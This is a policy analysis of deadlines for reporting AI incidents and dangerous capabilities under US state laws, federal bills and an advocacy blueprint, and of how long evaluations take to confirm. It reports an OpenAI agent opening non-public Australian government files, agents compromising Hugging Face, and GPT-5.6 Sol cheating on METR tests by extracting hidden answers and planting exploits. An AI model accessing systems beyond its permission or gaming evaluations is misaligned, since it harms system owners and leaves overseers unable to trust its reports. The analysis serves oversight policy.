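On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files. Fischer and Presta say the company waited a month after its discovery and then wrote to a general public inbox.

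The US state laws would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. If the definition had covered the breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 10 August, a month before it told the government, the report would have been due on 25 August under California's 15-day deadline, or 13 August under a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline would have brought the report forward by 12 days, but neither would have affected the 53 days before the discovery.

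Counting from the incident would not solve this. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described SB 53's window as 15 days from the incident, although the enacted text counts from discovery. Under that description, OpenAI's deadline would have been 3 July, more than five weeks before it knew of the breach. A company can meet such a deadline only if it happens to discover the incident in time, so a regulator would have to excuse most of the late reports.

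OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack faster. Its agents compromised the platform between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That delay of at least six days is still longer than New York's reporting window.

The delay before discovery depends partly on how hard a company looks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. If they found some of these by searching old logs, an earlier search would have found them too. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. Both measures would make such searches easier,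 but a law would also have to require the searches.

Another remedy is to limit investigations to ten days, as the US rule on dangerous consumer products does. This limit would work better for unauthorised access than for a capability milestone, because a log of visits to a government website is fairly easy to interpret. Even so, an AI company would need some first sign of trouble, comparable to a customer's complaint about a product, to start the ten days.

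A capability can go undiscovered until someone runs the right test. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to carry out lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. A reporting window that begins with a test result needs a schedule like this, because otherwise a company can delay reporting by testing less often.

Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI later apologised to Australia and conceded that it should have passed on its early findings before finishing its own inquiry. Staged reporting would have required this. An early notice would have carried little risk of a false alarm in this case, because the agent had left evidence of what it opened.

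### California's proposal for 48 hours

California may soon shorten its deadline. In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents became public, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

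The wider definition would probably matter more than shortening the deadline by 13 days. A 48-hour deadline that covered only deaths and billion-dollar losses would not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the wider definition, developers would have to report many more events whose seriousness is still unclear after two days. The current form is short enough for this, but developers would need a clear right to correct or withdraw a report.

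None of the recommendations that Newsom's office and CalMatters describe sets a deadline for reporting a capability milestone. But independent testing would cover all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An outside evaluator could then see a worrying result while the model was still internal. If the law also required the evaluator to notify the state, the reporting period could begin with that notice, as it does with an outside accountant's notice under Form 8-K.

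AI developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Companies can measure and date this, as they can training compute. They are unlikely to give a model large amounts of computing power for research it does badly, so the disclosures could be an early warning that a model can do AI research. Anthropic found that ability hard to judge in Mythos Preview.

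None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through.

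## Bills and blueprints that set a deadline for reporting capabilities

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would fill a gap in the enacted laws. It would give a developer seven days to tell the Department of Commerce that a model can help with cyberattacks, weapons or AI research, even if the model has harmed nobody. A policy blueprint from the same summer would allow four business days and cover only the automation of AI research. Both leave room for dispute about when the reporting period begins, which can shift the deadline by several weeks.

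### Seven days to tell the Department of Commerce

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026. A much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, already included a duty to report incidents. Moran thought a separate bill could win bipartisan support and move faster, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS, a business news site, summarised.

The bill lists both capabilities and incidents as "reportable activity". The capabilities are those that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems, with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with AI research itself. The incidents include theft of a model's weights, a model's attempts to escape human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. For example, a company might have to report that its model gave a user a workable plan for attacking a power grid, even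 if no attack followed because the user was just a curious student. The Secretary of Commerce could add other items by regulation.

The seven days start on the date the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary can shorten this period but can't lengthen it, and must require faster reports of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't set a deadline for these faster reports, so a Secretary could require reports of stolen weights within a day and leave the full week for test results, which take longer to interpret.

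One clause requires a "detailed description" within the seven days, but another requires the contents only "to the extent known" when the company files. The second clause is more realistic, and it fits another provision, which requires the Secretary to design the rules for cases in which the facts are incomplete. The company must then send supplemental reports as it learns more, but the bill sets no deadline in days for them. The company could use a supplemental report to say that its first report was wrong, although the bill has no procedure for withdrawing a report.

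Every report must give the date, or approximate period, when the developer "discovered the relevant information", so an official can at least see how long the company says it took to report. The SEC dropped a similar requirement from its cyber rule. The bill would be stronger if it also required the date of the first suspicious test result, because a company can claim it discovered a capability on the day its specialists agreed about it.

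### Protection for the developer and news for Congress

Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or agency proceeding, except to enforce the reporting duty. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Anyone who obtained the same facts independently could rely on them in court.

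Those provisions could conflict. If a report showed that thousands of employees had access to a model with a weapons capability, an order to restrict access would both regulate the company and reduce a risk. The exception for risks appears to take priority, so officials could probably cite the report as grounds for the order. But they would need another law to authorize the order, because the bill allows the Secretary to issue orders only to enforce the reporting duty.

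The reports would also be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, so the bill provides the disclosure to government that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted in 2024 but not the public disclosure they also wanted.

A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence, so a report ten days late could lead to a penalty of about $20 million. The penalty would follow a hearing at which the Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith. California's maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million.

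The Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary has 30 days for other reports, but that clause refers to "any report submitted under paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) of that subsection covers only supplemental reports. Read literally, the clause doesn't require the Secretary to tell Congress about an ordinary first report. The drafters may have meant paragraph (2) of the previous subsection, which lists reportable activity, and changing the cross-reference would fix the problem.

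The bill does not require Commerce to reply to the developer or test the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that if developers may release a model when the government misses its deadline for mandatory pre-release tests, the testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. A report due within seven days has the same weakness if nobody at Commerce can judge what it describes.

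### Capabilities as things that happen

The bill's central sentence fits incidents such as thefts better than capabilities, because it is odd to say that a capability "has occurred". A developer's lawyer could argue that the clause covers only occasions on which a model used the capability, such as an attack on a company's network. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the bill's list of named capabilities with little purpose. A drafter could remove the doubt by requiring a report when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a covered model "has" a listed capability.

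The bill's exclusion for behaviour seen in evaluations covers only the item on evading oversight, deceiving people and escaping control. It applies only when the evaluation alone brought out the behaviour, the model is not in "production deployment", and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. The bill doesn't define production deployment, so a company could argue that a model its own engineers use every day isn't in production.

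The bill has no such exclusion for cyber and weapons capabilities, which makes sense because developers learn of these abilities mainly through tests designed to bring them out. Excluding those tests would leave almost nothing to report. But the bill doesn't say how much elicitation counts. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards, and a company might argue that such a version is not the model it uses or sells. Commerce should reject that argument in its guidelines, since a thief who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards too.

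The item on AI research is narrower than it looks, because it requires evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has demonstrated the ability to materially speed up or automate AI research. Suppose an engineer asks a model to find a cheaper way to train its successor, and overnight the model designs and runs 40 experiments and cuts the cost by a fifth. On a literal reading, this wouldn't count because the engineer prompted the model, and a company could hand nearly all its research to AI models and have nothing to report as long as a person assigned the work.

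"Unprompted" might instead mean that nobody guided the model through the individual steps, in which case the 40 experiments would count. The drafters may also have wanted to catch models that start research on their own initiative, which would be alarming for other reasons. Deleting "when unprompted" would cover all of these cases. Even then, the developer would have to report a development only if it knew or reasonably believed it could have serious implications for national security or public safety, so it would still judge the importance of its own progress.

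The bill also doesn't separate new capabilities from old ones. Mythos Preview could already find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems in April 2026, so a later model of similar strength might meet the bill's cyber description from its first day. The bill doesn't say whether a developer must report every such model, every improved version or only the first, so officials could receive many reports that repeat what they already know. Regulations could avoid this by setting successive levels of ability and requiring a report when a model reaches a higher one.

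### Three dates for one weapons test

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the bill is law and covers a company's new internal model. On Monday 5 April 2027, the model outscores most specialists on written questions about growing a dangerous virus. On Monday 26 April, the company finishes a trial in which people with basic laboratory training wrote plans for growing it. Those who used the model wrote far better plans than those who had only the internet. One outside biologist thinks the plans would succeed, and another doubts that a beginner could carry them out. On Wednesday 19 May, the responsible executive determines that the model has crossed the company's threshold.

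Counting seven days from each date gives a deadline of 12 April, 3 May or 26 May. The written questions test what the model knows, but the weapons item refers to "uplift", meaning help that gives people an ability they would otherwise lack. The company could reasonably say on 5 April that it had not measured uplift, but the trial did measure it. Because the item covers capabilities that "could" materially help, the second biologist's doubts would not exempt the result from reporting. The best reading therefore counts from 26 April, which makes the report due on 3 May.

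If the company waited for its executive and filed on 26 May, the maximum penalty would exceed $40 million. Its defence would be that it held no belief until 19 May. The words "knows, or reasonably believes" give that defence some support, because on their face they require actual belief. A company whose managers avoided forming a view could say that the reporting period had not started.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, has better wording for its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Under that wording, the reporting period would begin with the trial results on 26 April, whatever the executive thought of them. Moran's bill could adopt the phrase and keep its seven-day deadline.

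The developer would also decide when to run the trial, since Moran's bill does not require any particular tests. If the developer had postponed the trial until July, it would have had only the written questions to explain until then.

### Four business days for the automation of AI research

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal AI law. It adapts the SEC's quarterly reports and Form 8-K to AI companies' research. Every covered developer would file a quarterly disclosure on how far it has automated its AI research and development, and would report any material change between filings within four business days.

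The blueprint covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A company can check both figures before it runs any evaluations. Moran's bill would have Commerce set the thresholds for coverage within 180 days of enactment, giving particular weight to the same capabilities that a developer must report, so a company might have to discover a capability before it knew that the law applied to its model.

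ARI gives three reasons for treating AI research separately. First, progress in automating this research could speed up every other dangerous capability and happen faster than the government revises its standards. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, which makes disclosure harder to set up later. Third, people disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence have commercial reasons to keep it private.

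The text of the blueprint counts the four business days from "discovery of a material shift", but its table counts them from the material change. Suppose that on Monday 3 May 2027 a company lets its AI agents start training experiments without asking a researcher. On Monday 7 June, the compliance team receives the figures for May, which show that autonomous work has risen from 20 to 45 per cent of the computing power used for research. The filing is due on Friday 11 June if the four days run from discovery, but if they run from the change, it was due on Friday 7 May, before the figures for May were available.

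The company knew on 3 May that it had changed the agents' permissions, but not how much the agents would use them. A final rule could require a short notice of the decision within four business days and the measurements later, as Form 8-K does when a company decides to close a factory but has not yet estimated the cost.

Automation can also rise gradually without anyone deciding to increase it. If the automated share grows by three percentage points every month, nobody can name the day of the change, so the deadline can only sensibly run from the day the company discovers it. But a company that measures its research once a quarter will only discover changes once a quarter, and the four-day filing will add nothing to the quarterly one. ARI would leave measurement rules and filing deadlines to a regulator, which could require monthly or weekly figures. This shouldn't cost much, because data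 centres already record which jobs use their chips.

### What a company would measure

The disclosures rest on figures that an outsider can audit. For example, an examiner can use the logs to check the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI has replaced, but only as a supplement, because nobody can observe how long a human would have taken to do the same work.

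However, the share of research computing power used for autonomous work can fall even when the amount grows. If autonomous work doubles from 10 units to 20 while the total for research grows from 100 to 400, its share falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask for the amounts as well. Computing power is also a poor measure of importance, since an experiment that uses little of it can produce a valuable idea.

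Each filing would also describe human review, including the fraction of the AI's outputs that a person has examined. If a company's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a day and its staff examine 200, the rate is 20 per cent. If the agents later produce 10,000 a day and the staff examine 400, the rate falls to 4 per cent even though the staff are reviewing twice as much.

ARI adds a test of whether the review is meaningful. People must be able to intervene, and actually do so, before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and the volume and speed of the work must still allow them to assess each distinct action. The supervisor must also have enough information and resources to verify the system's safety, and the company's procedures must keep people in control of the AI's autonomous decisions. Applying these conditions requires judgement, but an examiner could check time stamps to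 see whether, for example, a reviewer approved 300 changes in an hour.

The blueprint does not say how large a change must be to count as "material". AI research has no agreed equivalent of the "reasonable investor" standard in securities law, and an official worried about loss of control may care about a change that a company's managers regard as routine. A rule could set a numerical threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last quarterly filing. Measuring from the last filing would stop a company from treating several small increases separately.

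The blueprint's table suggests another definition of a material change. A material-change filing must list any responses that the change has activated under the developer's safety framework, so a rule could treat every change that activates a response as material. Companies might then write frameworks that activate responses late, but ARI's plan would require the frameworks to meet federal minimum standards.

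ARI would keep the filings confidential and protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. Developers would face penalties only for knowingly false statements or missing records, not for a truthful disclosure alone. These terms suit a four-day deadline because developers reporting that quickly will make some mistakes. After a worrying filing, the government could examine the developer and, in an extreme case, order a halt that would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

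The virus trial would not trigger the four-day filing because it does not involve automating AI research, the only subject for which ARI's blueprint sets a fixed deadline. The blueprint leaves weapons and other more familiar dangers to the safety frameworks that developers write, which must state "at what point the developer notifies federal authorities". The regulator could set a minimum standard for that notice, but the blueprint gives no number of days.

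### Bills that wait for an incident or an imminent risk

Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required even the smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. They then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

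The introduced bill cut the 15 days to 72 hours. It also defined critical safety incidents more broadly than California does. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The virus trial is none of these things. It would reach the government through the bill's required summaries of risk from internal use. A large developer must send these at least every three months, or on another schedule the government accepts. If the next summary were due on 30 June 2027, officials might learn of the 26 April result 65 days later, and only if the company had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk. The largest developers would also need an independent verifier, which would have to report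 at least every six months and send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back.

The duty to send quarterly summaries misses developers that spend heavily but earn little. It applies only to "large" developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A company that spent billions on a powerful model, used it only internally and earned nothing would have to report incidents but not send summaries, even though outsiders would find the progress of such a developer hardest to see. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out a similar gap in the earlier draft and gives Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as the obvious example. ARI avoids this gap by considering only spending.

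Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also give developers 15 days to report incidents, which is longer than Moran's FRONTIER Act would give them to report capabilities.

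Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress. Politico described it in October 2026, and a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, summarizes the main points. Outside evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would separately have to report major safety incidents.

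Giving the duty to an outside evaluator takes the decision away from the company, as the accountant's notice does under Form 8-K. But the deadline runs from the end of the assessment. Suppose an evaluator sees an alarming result on 6 May 2027 and completes the assessment on Friday 11 June. The report would be due on Monday 14 June, 39 days after the result. It would be safer to require the evaluator to report an imminent risk as soon as it has good evidence, with the rest of the assessment to follow.

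The "imminent" standard is also hard for a capability to meet. Under the draft, the government could seek to block a model only if it could foresee an imminent catastrophe, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. An evaluator might conclude that an internal model could help someone make a biological weapon but that no outsider could currently access it. The evaluator could honestly decide that the risk was not imminent, even though the finding is important.

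Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a legislative outline on 30 November. It included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a wait would make the length of the reporting window less critical for AI research. A developer could take a month to confirm and report a result, and officials would still have at least 30 days before the company used the model to develop its successor. The wait would protect less against weapons or hacking, because a model can be dangerous in those fields without helping to build another.

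### Where the federal proposals stood in December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would widen the bill's rules on reporting incidents. It would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more advanced AI with little human involvement, and undergo audits of it. These changes could bring the bill close to ARI's blueprint, but the summary mentions no number of days. If the bill required disclosure without setting a deadline, later regulations would have to settle the deadline, which is the most contested part.

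The revised bill would override only state laws less strict than it is. This affects deadlines because the earlier Great American AI Act draft would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, and its 15-day deadline was longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. It can be hard to tell which of two deadlines is stricter, though, when they start from different events.

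The SAFE AI Act was at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November. An outline can show what its sponsors intend, but it can't settle the disputes over "unprompted" and "discovery", which depend on exact statutory wording.

Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, has introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to his office, federal evaluators could instead ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review. Officials wouldn't have to wait for a company to decide that a change is material, but they would have to know when to ask. Company reports and federal requests would work well together, with a current report prompting a request for the underlying data.

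Whitesides and Moran lead a new House caucus on AI safety with Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. They have little time left in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

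## How long it takes to confirm an evaluation result

Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report a capability, and ARI's blueprint would give them four business days to report a change in how they use AI for research. Whether that is enough depends on how long a developer needs to check whether a striking test result is genuine. The simplest automated tests take a few days, a careful measurement takes a week or two, and a trial with human participants can take months. Developers and evaluators don't seem to have published durations for several steps in between.

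### One day of testing and a week or two of checking

A developer can usually compare a new model with an older one on automated tests within days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. If the model might be near a threshold, the developer also tests it for particular skills that experts consider obstacles for an attacker, such as practical laboratory work. These tests take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if a finding needs more investigation or more experts. The report gives no duration for the most realistic tests, which simulate a large part of an attack.

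METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set.

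These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day. In practice, equipment breaks down or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs. They also check whether the model had enough room to work and search the records for cheating, and several people review any suspicious runs. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Buying more computers wouldn't shorten it much, because most of the time goes on preparation and checking.

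A developer already has access to its own model, so it should be able to start testing sooner than METR can. METR's results can also take much longer than two weeks to appear. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, 31 days after Anthropic announced the model, though it warns that limited staff time delays some results.

Repeat runs are necessary because a model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of METR's tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model has an even chance of passing a test, a single run will miss the ability half the time, but six independent runs will all miss it only once in 64 times. Repeating a test is one of the quicker checks, since the runs can take place at the same time.

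### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is harder to deal with. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

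METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. By that rule, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

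If a law had set a milestone at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have missed it under METR's usual method and passed it under the other two. The results differ because each method uses a different definition of success. An extra week of testing would not settle which definition to use, so the law would have to specify one in advance.

Treating cheating as failure is sensible for a test of software engineering, but it could hide that a model has some skill at hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A developer that threw out those runs as invalid might discard evidence about a different milestone.

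METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. The judgement was reasonable, but it was not based on the measurement METR had set out to make.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But if a law started the reporting window when an outside evaluator gave notice, it would have to override any agreement that let the developer block that notice.

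### A correction to the statistics

Some errors are discovered only after publication. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is one half when t equals h. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks.

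On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its estimates of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time (METR, 2026). Its calculation had wrongly penalised steep curves of success rate against task length. This made the curves too shallow, which lengthened the estimated time horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 20 February, so the first published figure for that model stood for 11 days.

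The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it also depended on choices that others might reasonably make differently. Using only tasks that METR had kept private reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the model was credited with more passes, because removing the odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

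The times humans need to complete the tasks are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The confidence intervals often extend from about half to double the main estimate, and most reasonable alternative estimates fall inside them. A ten-hour legal threshold based only on the main estimate would therefore have been a poor way to classify Opus 4.6. A rule could instead require a report when the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, but developers would then report more models that fall short of it.

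OpenAI made a simpler correction on 22 September 2026, when it revised some health-test scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the test wrongly. It had published the scores 19 days earlier. The test did not measure a dangerous ability, but no practical reporting window would be long enough to catch every mistake like this.

### Contamination in the hacking tests

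A high score can mislead if the model has already seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the training data was contaminated with material about these flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that to break in.

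OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The ability was therefore real, although it may have been weaker than the perfect score suggested.

OpenAI doesn't say how many days this took. It can't have completed the set before August, and it described the results on 1 September. A developer could save some of that time by keeping an unused test ready. OpenAI also used a test built from 19 privately written programs, and this test needed no replacement because the model could not have seen the programs.

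### What the test harness adds

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to a test and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

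The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points above its score in the standard harness with maximum reasoning, so the choice of harness affected the score far more than reasoning effort did.

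Many people, including TNW in its early coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Officials could make the same mistake if a developer reported only a score, so a capability report should name the harness.

The higher score is usually more relevant for judging whether a model has reached a milestone, because it is closer to what the model can do with good tools. The standard score is better for comparing models. A developer that tests only with the standard harness might honestly report that a model is well below a threshold, even though a competent user could help the model cross it.

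Developers don't appear to publish how long they spend on stronger elicitation, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often find better methods soon after a model's release, and suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time. Unless a reporting rule sets a standard for elicitation, a developer could always say that it needed more time. The rule could require developers to put in a set amount of effort, or at least to use the best harness they already have.

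### Experts, outside testers and the decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. No single test score can establish this, so OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack real software in a laboratory.

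The specialists supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. These figures cover the model's attempts, and OpenAI doesn't say how long its specialists spent on preparation and checking.

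A report after the first 29 hours would have been premature, though it would have proved correct. The model needed only 12 more hours of work to show that the attack also worked on the real browser, so even a short reporting window starting with the first success could have covered that check.

Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because the targets and conditions differed. For example, OpenAI's specialists let the model use the web, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

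OpenAI does not say how long Irregular's work took, or how long the nonprofit SecureBio's biology tests on Astra took. Delaney and colleagues cite three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5. An outside tester may also have to wait for a developer to provide a suitable version of the model, so getting a result could take longer than the testing itself.

Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is enough. Because "many" systems has no set number, reasonable people could disagree about whether one browser and one operating system qualify. At most developers, the people who test models are separate from those who develop them, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping the final decision separate as well. This protects the testers from commercial pressure but gives executives an opportunity to delay. Companies don't usually publish how long the decision takes. In Astra's case, OpenAI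 made a preliminary decision one night and announced it the next day.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

For biology, the strongest evidence comes from watching people work in a laboratory, which is also by far the slowest method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory tasks by randomly assigning 153 of them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

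In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the internet group, so the trial found no significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but this difference could have been chance.

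Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers later estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from a decrease of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. A company that ran this trial to learn whether its model had crossed a threshold might have spent a summer on it and still been unsure.

The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The researchers presumably knew the main result well before then, and a developer would not have to wait for publication to report it. But the researchers also had to design the trial and recruit participants before June. By the time such a trial ends, the developer may already have a stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these studies periodically to assess the general risk from AI, since testing every model this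 way may not be feasible.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

Developers deal with this uncertainty through precautionary designation. They treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they can't rule it out, and apply the stronger protections while they continue to investigate. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger security and tighter limits on dangerous answers.

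OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability for biological and chemical risks without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The company had warned publicly in June that its models were approaching that level.

It is hard to prove that a model has reached the High threshold because of how the threshold is worded. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it as requiring that the model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. To prove this, a company would have to show how much worse the novices would have done without the model, which Hong and colleagues spent a summer trying to measure.

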